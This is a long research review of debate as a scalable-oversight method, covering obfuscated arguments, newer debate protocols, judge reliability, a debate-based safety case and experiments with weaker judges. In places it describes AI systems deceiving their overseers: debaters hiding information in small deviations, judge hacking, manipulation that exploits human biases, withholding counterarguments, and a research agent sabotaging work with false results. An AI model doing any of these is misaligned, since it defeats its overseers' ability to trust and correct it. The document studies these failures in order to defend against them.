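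Many tasks may be robust, or researchers can make them so by asking several people the same question. But a contract that one misplaced comma can ruin is not robust as it stands. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every computation involving a black box. Debate's stronger assumptions are therefore still useful where one mistake in a long document matters.

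Even where those assumptions hold, the theorems guarantee only that the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse the protocol for noisy human answers. The judge has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities, so Alice can shade them slightly and still win. The pattern of these deviations can pass on information about an unrelated matter, which nobody is checking for, while the verdict remains correct. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

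### What "no limit on the gap" means

In these proofs, the honest strategy works against a liar with any amount of computation, as long as the honest debater can carry it out. Extra computation cannot make true parts add up to a false total or make H misread a step.

The judge's share of the work can be very small. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure it by the number of bits the judge has to read. For a calculation by a circuit of about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. One debater uses 20 bits to name the gate he disputes, and the judge reads three more for that gate's output and two inputs. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters.

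The first difficulty with trained models is that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. OpenAI's announcement of *AI safety via debate* acknowledged that self-play had worked well in Go and other games but came with no theoretical guarantee of optimal play or correct statements. A model can be far more capable than its judge in general and still miss the one false step in an opponent's argument.

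The judge in the proof also differs from a human judge. H is a fixed algorithm chosen to suit the problem, so flattery and persistence don't affect it. Irving and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable system could talk a person into doing something dangerous, and they suggest keeping statements short to make this harder. In the theorem's terms, a person who gives in to such text is a different H, for which there may be no guarantee. More capable models may also be better at finding such text, so a wider capability gap can make a human judge less reliable even though it makes no difference in the proof.

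Go comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a Go program, as a debate system with the rules of the game as its judge, and neither player can dispute the final count. A debate about whether a study has a clear flaw fits the conditions less well, because its last step depends on a person's opinion.

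## Arguments too large to check, and the debate protocols built to handle them

The theorem in *AI safety via debate* assumes an honest debater who can always find the false part of an opponent's argument. In 2019 a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in every role, and the honest debaters often could not find it.

### Trials with human debaters

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates in which two people who understood a question argued in front of a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts.

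The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target high because a small statistical edge over a baseline would not have shown that honesty had a clear, systematic advantage. In later trials they accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, which gave them careful judges who knew little physics.

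Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak points. The team therefore made the debaters break their arguments into a few short claims. Each round took up one disputed claim from the round before, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrowest claim.

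Short claims are easy to make ambiguous. When a dishonest debater said that an iceberg's displacement increases as its trapped air escapes, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. The claim was true on one reading but did not support the debater's wrong answer, while on the other it supported that answer but was false. The debater could switch between readings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

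The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know what has happened since, so it cannot adjust its definitions to suit the current dispute. (Developers can copy a model, but the human debaters had to imitate this by going back and replaying rounds.)

A harder problem was that, under the team's rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. Barnes played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that the jets would travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one jet would travel further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

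### One flaw among a thousand claims

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report that dishonest debaters can often construct such obfuscated arguments on purpose. They give a recipe from formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false as far as either debater can tell. She then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
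2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. Neither Bob nor Alice can tell which. Alice then supports each claim with two more, built in the same way, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

A claim picked at random from these passes inspection 99.9% of the time. If the judge inspects ten different claims, the chance of finding the flaw is about 1%, and an even chance takes 512 inspections. Following a single path through the argument does not help either, because Bob has to guess at each of the ten splits and reaches the false claim in only about one debate out of 1,024. In the prime-counting debate, Bob reached the error in four splits because he knew the true count for every range.

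The search is much easier if the argument contains many errors. With 100 false claims among the 1,024, ten random inspections find at least one about 64% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough to search, or robust enough that the conclusion holds unless they contain many flaws. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

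### Why the honest debater loses

Bob may have excellent reasons for thinking F is false. Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor in practice, though a quick test shows it is not prime. Alice says it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows one of these two claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number.

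Bob can present his own proof, but Alice can object that one of its steps is wrong and say that she does not know which. The judge then has two long arguments, and almost every step anyone inspects is correct. If the judge thinks it 50% likely that Alice's argument contains one false claim among 1,024, inspecting ten claims and finding nothing wrong lowers that probability only to 49.8%.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA argument would succeed in practice, because Bob could probably persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking his proof. They found no such visible difference in difficulty in the physics debates. Honest arguments were also long, with around 30 claims even in trees that were less than half complete. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim.

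A commenter on *Debate update* suggested a further debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from experience with many similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps a judge can follow. The exchange also shows that nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. This weakens the evidence, because better debaters might have found some of them.

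In these cases Alice is no more capable than Bob and knows no more about the flaw than he does. The honest advantage can therefore fail between equals, even if the judge assesses every step perfectly. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano put the limit at the complexity class MA instead of PSPACE. MA covers questions for which one party can write out a complete proof of manageable length and a judge, who may use random checks, can verify it without a debate.

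### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate gets round the problem by having a debater write out every step, which is impossible for very long arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to splitting arguments into parts but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Bob, the estimator, states probabilities, and Alice, the prover, has to show that they are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

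1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice declares Bob's probability too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into q subclaims, and an agreed rule determines how their truth or falsehood settles the question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for scoring, and the rule converts the result into a "yes" or "no". Alice gains on average if Bob's new probabilities disagree with his old one in the direction she named, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
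5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues on that.

When the splitting ends, the human judge decides only the one small claim that is left, and the players compare Bob's probability for that claim with the judge's decision. All the rewards come from this comparison, except for a small one that Alice gets at the start for agreeing with Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Bob gives the original question a 30% chance of "yes", but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%. If Alice says 30% is too low, she gains 0.5 on average, before any scaling.

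Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says this is too low and the judge determines whether the subclaim she picks is true, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. In the older protocol, Bob lost when nobody could find the flaw, but here Alice gains nothing on average from the flaw being hard to find.

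If Alice is honest and knows the answers, Bob cannot win by being unreasonably sceptical. She can keep choosing the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth, until he either contradicts his earlier estimate or disagrees with the judge. The rewards grow with each round, so catching him late makes up for anything she lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy of Alice's, some Bob can keep her gains from obfuscation close to zero using "computational effort comparable to" hers. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 when q is two and about a billion when q is ten, so the bound guarantees comparable effort only when q is small. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find a suitable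 Bob some other way.

The guarantee holds on average over a range of questions, not for each one. It also assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium).

### Stable and unstable arguments

An honest Alice also needs a stable way to split the question. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims and f the rule that combines them. Let z′ be a randomly altered set of answers in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every such z′,

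P[f(z′) ≠ f(z)] ≤ ρε.

A small ρ means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Without this condition, Bob could be badly wrong about the original question but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and so be penalized only slightly. The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which left an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and are authors on the July 2026 version.

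As an example of a stable question, suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most of the studies find this. A critic has to discredit 100 of the 400 to overturn the majority. If the critic picks those 100 at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being discredited, and the majority is certain to disappear. A 25% change in the parts therefore produces a 100% change in the whole, so ρ is 4.

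If the conclusion requires all 600 studies to be right, the critic needs to discredit only one. Each study then has a 1 in 600 chance of being the one at fault, and ρ is 600. Questions like this violate the stability condition unless ρ is set very high. They include long mathematical proofs, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument, and votes that one ballot would reverse.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true and both debaters know it, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety, since a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. They suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and debate only the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

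Sometimes a debater can also make an argument more stable. In code review, Alice could supply many overlapping tests so that the case for the program does not depend on any one of them. Stability is harder to achieve if a single unusual input would cause serious damage, because passing many tests gives little evidence about how the program handles that input.

### The best possible protocol for stable arguments

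*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition and drops several others. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed threshold ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judge decides the last subclaim.

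Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false or estimate the probabilities. If Alice's original answer is wrong, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of times the claim is split. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim in a stable split always wins, so repeating the debate doesn't hurt her.

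The saving over a full search can be very large. Suppose each claim splits into 99 subclaims, three times over, with the same rule applied each time.

| What the conclusion needs at each split | ρ | Debates per catch, at most (ρ³) | Final claims in the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with two-thirds in favour | about 4 | about 64 | 970,299 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
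| All 99 subclaims | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

In the first row, 300 repetitions would catch a false answer about 99% of the time. In the last row, debate is no better than searching the whole tree.

This protocol works for each question instead of on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice's particular strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

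They also prove that no set of rules can do fundamentally better on the same decomposition if human judgement can be used only by asking it questions. If every split has sensitivity at least ρ and the final claims are all different, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ questions. Bob can answer some of these himself by predicting what a human would decide, so the burden may fall more on computation than on the judge's time.

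A better protocol would therefore have to use more information about how human judgement works. The proof of IP = PSPACE uses such information about the program being checked, but Li and colleagues think a similar approach is implausible for people, because it would require something like reading the code that implements a person's judgement. They leave open whether Bob could do better by using his own ability to solve the problems Alice solves.

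### What the judge reads and what the debaters must learn

A result similar to the 23-bit one for a million-gate circuit holds for every question that debate can decide efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of bits the judge must read, called the debate query complexity, grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length.

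They also show that the judge cannot read many fewer bits and still decide correctly. If each bit determines where to look next, a judge who reads 20 bits can reach at most about a million different places. The judge must therefore read about 20 bits when the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input. Choosing places at random saves at most three bits, even if the verdict may be wrong up to a third of the time.

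However, these results put no limit on the debaters' computation, so they do not address obfuscated arguments. In the example with 1,024 claims, Bob needs only ten bits to tell the judge which claim is false, but he does not know which one it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the logarithmic figure still holds when the debaters have limited computation, and whether it holds in debates between real language models.

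*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption, made in most earlier proofs, that the judge is known. Its debaters know only a set of possible judges that includes the real one, and they have to learn from experience what convinces that judge. After each debate they learn the verdict, but never whether the answer was right.

Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which two opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, but two cooperating debaters do after a fixed number of mistakes. They define a "debate learning dimension" for cooperating debaters, which gives the smallest number of mistakes that any deterministic strategy can guarantee. So even when a winning argument exists, as the earlier theorems require, competition may not lead the debaters to find it.

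Errors by the judge can also lead to many more mistakes. For any constant m above 1, Lechner and colleagues find problems on which the best debaters make m mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of m × k mistakes if the judge errs in k rounds. If m is 10, for example, 100 bad verdicts could lead to about 1,000 wrong answers. With ordinary labelled data, 100 bad labels would add roughly 100 mistakes plus a smaller term. These are worst cases, and the result does not show how often they would occur in real training.

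### Translating the limit into a capability gap

These bounds depend on the number of splits, the sensitivity of each, the computation available to the debaters and the set of judges they might face. None of them contains a term for how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. In the work on stability, the judge is just a source of correct answers to small questions.

A gap in capability could still affect the number of splits, because the debate has to continue until it reaches a claim the judge can decide. With ρ = 4, each extra split multiplies the number of debates needed to catch a false answer by four. A judge who needs ten splits could require about a million debates, while a more capable judge who needs only five could require about a thousand.

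Some work supports this link. Barnes and Christiano observe that an argument can be compact when it uses an expert's concepts, but becomes much longer for someone who lacks them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) similarly notes that a computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but infeasibly long in a form a human can judge.

But no single point on a general capability scale marks where debate fails for every kind of question. A judge who understands buoyancy can settle the iceberg question sooner than a judge with the same general rating who doesn't. The type of question can also matter more than the judge. In the table above, changing the rule from a comfortable majority to "all 99" raises the number of debates needed from about 64 to nearly a million, with the same judge and debaters. Even a judge exactly as capable as the debaters can fail on an obfuscated argument,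 because none of them can find the flaw.

Lechner and colleagues also question using computation as the scale, arguing that AI systems will probably outdo people more by having learned facts about the world that people don't know than by raw computation. A model may produce a correct answer from patterns in its data without having a step-by-step argument for it. Both stability-based protocols require an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, so they offer no guarantee in that case, however small the gap in computing power.

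Researchers could estimate an exchange rate for one type of question by giving the same arguments to judges of different ability and recording how far each argument must be split before each judge decides correctly. They would also need to measure ρ at every split, because a judge who needs more splits may also need less stable ones.

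## How reliable the judge has to be

The protocols for stable arguments need a judge who answers small questions correctly. People make mistakes even on small questions, and debaters have a reason to look for those mistakes because the verdict determines their reward.

### A threshold of judging ability

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier. It can help a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look, because an honest debater points to the right ones. It can also help a judge who is biased but willing to reconsider once someone exposes the bias. But a judge who welcomes any statement that supports the bias will reward debaters for making more such statements, and may end up more biased.

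If this model is right, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for judges below it. This threshold is close to a failure point, but it is a level of judge ability, not a gap between judge and debaters. Irving and Askell do not say where it lies. They call the model "only intuition" and suggest two ways it could be wrong. Debate might neither clearly work nor clearly fail across a very wide range of ability, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They are also unsure whether people are above or below the threshold.

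They define ability as how well a judge can tell whether a debater is being truthful. They distinguish this from knowledge of a subject, which often doesn't carry over to other subjects, whereas skill at evaluating arguments might. They hope researchers can find or train "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who predicted world events better than many professionals.

The threshold is hard to measure because the result also depends on the debaters. If the dishonest debater lies badly, the honest one wins and the judge looks reliable. Irving and Askell therefore ask whether the *winning* strategy is honest, and answering that requires debaters good enough to find that strategy. A judge who passes the test with today's debaters could fail it with more capable ones, so the capability gap still matters even though it is not part of the threshold.

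The rules of the debate also matter. In an informal trial, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised this. In the next trial, Irving and Askell fixed this by letting a judge ask questions throughout the debate.

### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, and a model that imitates human judgement decides who wins. The argument depends on the following assumptions, which the UK government's AI Security Institute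 (UK AISI) explains in a post about the work.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Good human input | Human answers, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge |
| Exploration | The debaters do not avoid strategies that would earn them a high reward |
| No obfuscated arguments | Such arguments do not win; prover-estimator debate is meant to ensure this |
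| Continued training | Debate training goes on during use, so that the error rate does not drift upwards |
| Low stakes | A small number of wrong decisions can do only a small amount of damage |
| Limited capability | The system is "not extremely superhuman" |

The low-stakes assumption determines how many errors the developer can accept. Suppose serious harm takes at least 50 bad actions, and the agent takes 10,000 actions before the next round of training. An error rate below 0.5% is low enough. If one bad action can cause serious harm, even a rate of 0.01% would lead to one on average. Buhl and colleagues try to keep the stakes low by running the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours on a problem that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre.

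The exploration assumption covers a failure that even a perfect judge could not prevent. A debater might be able to make a good counterargument but withhold it to keep humans from learning of it. The judge then never sees the argument, so training never reinforces it. UK AISI does not know how to rule this out. One early idea is to train one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, its opponent probably had no strong replies left to find.

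Thorough exploration helps when the judge rewards the right things, but it also makes debaters more likely to find any exploitable weaknesses in the judge. Solving the exploration problem without reducing judge error could therefore make the outcome worse.

UK AISI does not believe anyone can currently make a strong alignment argument on this basis. It treats the gaps in the argument as a research programme, and suggests that developers could combine debate with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour or studies of its internal workings. This is a reasonable way to use an incomplete argument, provided the other evidence doesn't rely on the same judges. The limit to systems that are "not extremely superhuman" is one of the few statements in the debate literature about how wide a capability gap a proposal is meant to cover, but it gives developers no measure they could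 check.

### Random and systematic errors

An error rate alone does not show whether a judge is good enough for training. Suppose a judge picks the wrong side in 20% of debates, purely by chance. Honest debaters still win 800 out of 1,000, so training favours honesty. If the judge decides each debate five times and the majority verdict counts, the error rate falls to about 6%. With 21 verdicts, it falls to about 0.1%.

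Now suppose judge B is wrong in only 2% of debates, always because it believes any argument with a certain irrelevant feature. Few arguments have this feature at first, so B looks much better than A. During training, a debater learns to add the feature to every lie, and wins whenever its honest opponent doesn't do the same. B could then be wrong in almost every debate, and asking it 21 times would produce the same wrong verdict each time.

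In the safety case, the developer runs several debates about each research paper from the agent and uses the paper only if it passes every time. If the judge wrongly passes a false paper 10% of the time by chance, all five of five independent debates will pass it once in 100,000 attempts. But if the judge has a consistent blind spot for that paper's flaw, all five may pass it. Buhl and colleagues therefore exclude questions about values and keep to technical ones, where they expect people to have less systematic bias.

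According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk. Judge hacking means learning to exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of arguing for the right answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a weaker model as judge, calls judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. Word limits prevented it in that study, but they can also stop a debater from fully explaining a subtle error.

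Juries help to the extent that their members make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for this. If each of K judges has error rate ε, and c is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, the variance of the panel's error is

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)c].

If judges' errors are uncorrelated (c = 0), a panel of ten has a tenth of the variance of a single judge, but if they are perfectly correlated (c = 1), adding judges doesn't reduce the variance at all. At c = 0.5, a panel of any size still has at least half the variance of a single judge. In the study's tests, the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. The best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

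Carro and colleagues tested juries in debates and found a similarly small benefit from voting alone. Individual human participants were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, and majority votes were right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident participants raised the jury's accuracy to 65.3%.

Diversity had a clearer effect when language models discussed a debate before deciding. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels mixed different models, but not when all seven judges were copies of one model. This supports using diverse juries, but the experiment did not include debaters trained against the panels. Such debaters would look for arguments that mislead most of the jurors at once, and diversity would protect the jury only as long as those arguments were hard to find.

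### People judging manipulated debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether human judges have systematic weaknesses of this kind. Language models wrote debates about four short detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in styles designed to exploit known biases in human judgement. They rewrote the true side as often as the false one, so they could separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of being right.

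Each of 369 participants judged one debate without reading the story and received a bonus for naming the culprit. Of these, 297 saw a manipulated debate and 72 saw an unmanipulated one.

| Debate | Judges | Share who chose the side that spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side manipulated | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker manipulated | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker manipulated | 149 | 49.7% |

Liu and colleagues estimate that manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between the last two rows. However, in the first row, manipulation seems to have helped only the second speaker, and by a great deal. That row has only 72 judges, so this could be chance.

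The judges did barely better than chance, finding the culprit in about 51% of debates without manipulation and 52% of debates with it. Manipulation helped the true side as often as the false side, so it did not lower the overall figure. In training, a debater would use whatever worked for the side it had to defend. No group judged the cases without a debate, so the experiment cannot show whether debate made these judges more or less accurate.

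Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time, but accuracy did not differ meaningfully between confidence levels. Confidence was therefore useless as a guide to who was right. There is little evidence that it was misleading, though more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side.

Carro and colleagues found the opposite in debates without planted manipulation. Their human participants were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Perhaps confidence is informative until a debater sets out to exploit the judge. The two experiments also used different topics and participants, so comparing them can't settle this. A developer who planned to train only on confident verdicts would need to test that plan against debaters who are trying to defeat it.

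Warning judges about manipulation may not help much. About 55% of judges who saw a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who saw an unmanipulated one. The 30% who later identified the manipulated side had chosen that side less often than the others had (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. People who said they had experience judging debates were not more accurate either, which makes it less likely that superjudges can be found by looking at their background.

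A serious objection to treating these results as a test of debate is that Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's turns. The opponent therefore never rebutted the manipulated argument, and rebuttal is the main protection debate is supposed to offer. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these styles of argument when the other side doesn't address them. An opponent trained to expose them might remove much of the effect.

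The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the effect is probably larger than the same styles would produce without this selection. This objection is weaker than the one about the missing reply, because training also selects arguments that work, and over far more attempts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they told their debaters to use these styles and did not study whether training would produce them.

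Some systematic errors are easy to correct once they are known. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so this difference may only mean that two of the four stories were easier. If the order did cause the difference, holding each debate in both orders, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, would cancel it.

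Liu and colleagues also suggest checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding. Checklists have made courtroom judges more consistent with one another, which helps with random error. But judges who share a bias can all agree and still be wrong, so a checklist has to address the particular mistake they tend to make.

### True statements chosen to mislead

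A judge who always reaches the right verdict may still be misled about something else. Suppose a debate is about whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The drug does, and ten sound trials support this. The honest debater cites only the four that tested an expensive version of the drug. Every statement is true and the verdict is correct, but the judge leaves with the impression that the cheap version doesn't work. The opponent knows about the other six trials but has no reason to mention them, because they would strengthen the honest debater's case.

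Holland and colleagues call this behaviour task-admissible latent optimisation. The debater has a task objective, which is to win, and a latent objective, which can be anything else the debate could achieve. Among the strategies that win often enough, it picks the one that best serves the latent objective. The problem exists whenever there are several ways to win, as there usually are for a debater with many true facts to choose from.

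The theorem is about information carried by small deviations in a debater's probabilities, which is a narrower case than the drug example. It counts that information whether or not the judge notices it or interprets it correctly, so it does not show that a person's beliefs would change. The detective experiment gives some support to the broader concern, because its debaters had to keep to the facts of the story and their style still affected the verdicts.

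As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues add a check across a series of rounds for small deviations in the same direction that would go unnoticed individually. The check gives the judge more work and limits only the strategy they analysed.

Developers can also widen the question under debate. In the safety case, Buhl and colleagues would have debaters argue about whether a research paper is informative as an answer to the original question, as well as whether it contains untrue claims. In the drug example, the opponent could then win by pointing to the six missing trials. But someone would have to think of asking whether the omission matters, and the judge would have to decide, which is less clear-cut than deciding whether a statement is true.

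## Debate experiments with a judge weaker than the debaters

Most early debate experiments put judges at a disadvantage by hiding the QuALITY stories from them. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team to argue in front of judges who had not read the story. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, reports that these judges did significantly better after a debate than after consultancy, and that their confidence predicted their accuracy better.

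In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, again with the story hidden from the judge, and found that weaker models also judged more accurately with a debate. According to Carro and colleagues, judges became even more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness could also have helped the dishonest debater mislead the judge, so it must have helped the honest debater more. Debaters in the QuALITY experiments could cite verified quotations, which probably favoured the debater whose answer the story supported.

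Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image-based reasoning, in which no text was hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a random answer to argue for, but a consultant who is wrong half the time is an easy baseline. Judges were more accurate with debate than alone when text was hidden from them, but results were mixed on the other tasks. Stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy by less than in earlier studies.

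Carro and colleagues report that, on tasks without hidden text, debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when the judge and debaters were the same model. That would mean debate can fail when the capability gap is too small or too large.

### Five pairs of models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a version of debate in which neither debater has to defend a falsehood. A proposer writes an answer and argues for it. The same model, acting as a critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer argues without a critic.

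Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of one grid turning into another and applies it to a new grid. Both sets have reliable answer keys. They measured the capability gap by solve rate, the share of problems each model solves alone.

They scored the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 for the verdict "incorrect" is high only if the judge catches most of the wrong answers and is usually right when it calls an answer wrong. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "correct". If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but scores only 41 out of 100 on macro-F1.

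| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solve rates | Gap, points | Debate's gain over consultancy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |
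| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |

The three code pairings show that the size of this gap does not determine the benefit. Qwen3.5-35B solves 13.2 points more problems than Qwen3-4B, yet debate did nothing for the smaller model as judge. Qwen3.5-122B is only 8.5 points ahead of Qwen3.5-35B, and debate improved the judge's score by 14.0. The gpt-oss pairing has almost the same gap, 8.7 points, and no clear benefit. All three pairings worked on the same set of problems, so the subject matter can't explain the difference. (The experiment could have missed gains smaller than about three to five points.)

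### The critic has to be better at checking

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to whether the critic offers the judge a "usable advantage". The critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when shown only the problem and the answer. The judge must also check what the critic says, instead of summarising it as one side's testimony.

The critic's lead in the next table is calculated from the error counts that Elasky and colleagues publish. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

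| Debaters and judge | Critic's lead over the judge, points of macro-F1 | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | about +19 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | about +16 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | about +12 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | about +1 | 67% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | about −6 | 82% | 31% |

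This explains the odd result with Qwen3-4B. Its debater is 13 points better than the judge at solving problems but only about one point better at recognising a wrong solution, so the critic's opinion could barely help the judge. With gpt-oss, the judge's own assessment was more reliable than the critic's. Elasky and colleagues call that critic's deficit slight, but by their counts it is around six points.

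Recursive reward modelling relies on evaluation being easier than generation, and it was in all five pairings. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems classified 76–91% of answers correctly. But this didn't guarantee that debate would help, because checking is also easier than solving for the judge. The benefit of debate depends on how much better the critic is than the judge at checking answers.

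One of the programming problems is an example of successful checking. It asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. That total can never be below 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below n. Qwen3.5-35B, judging alone, went through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through its own three-node case and found that the program returned a tree with a total of 5 when asked for less.

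The gpt-oss judge behaved differently on another problem. The critic correctly warned that the program failed when n = 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program treats that case separately, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

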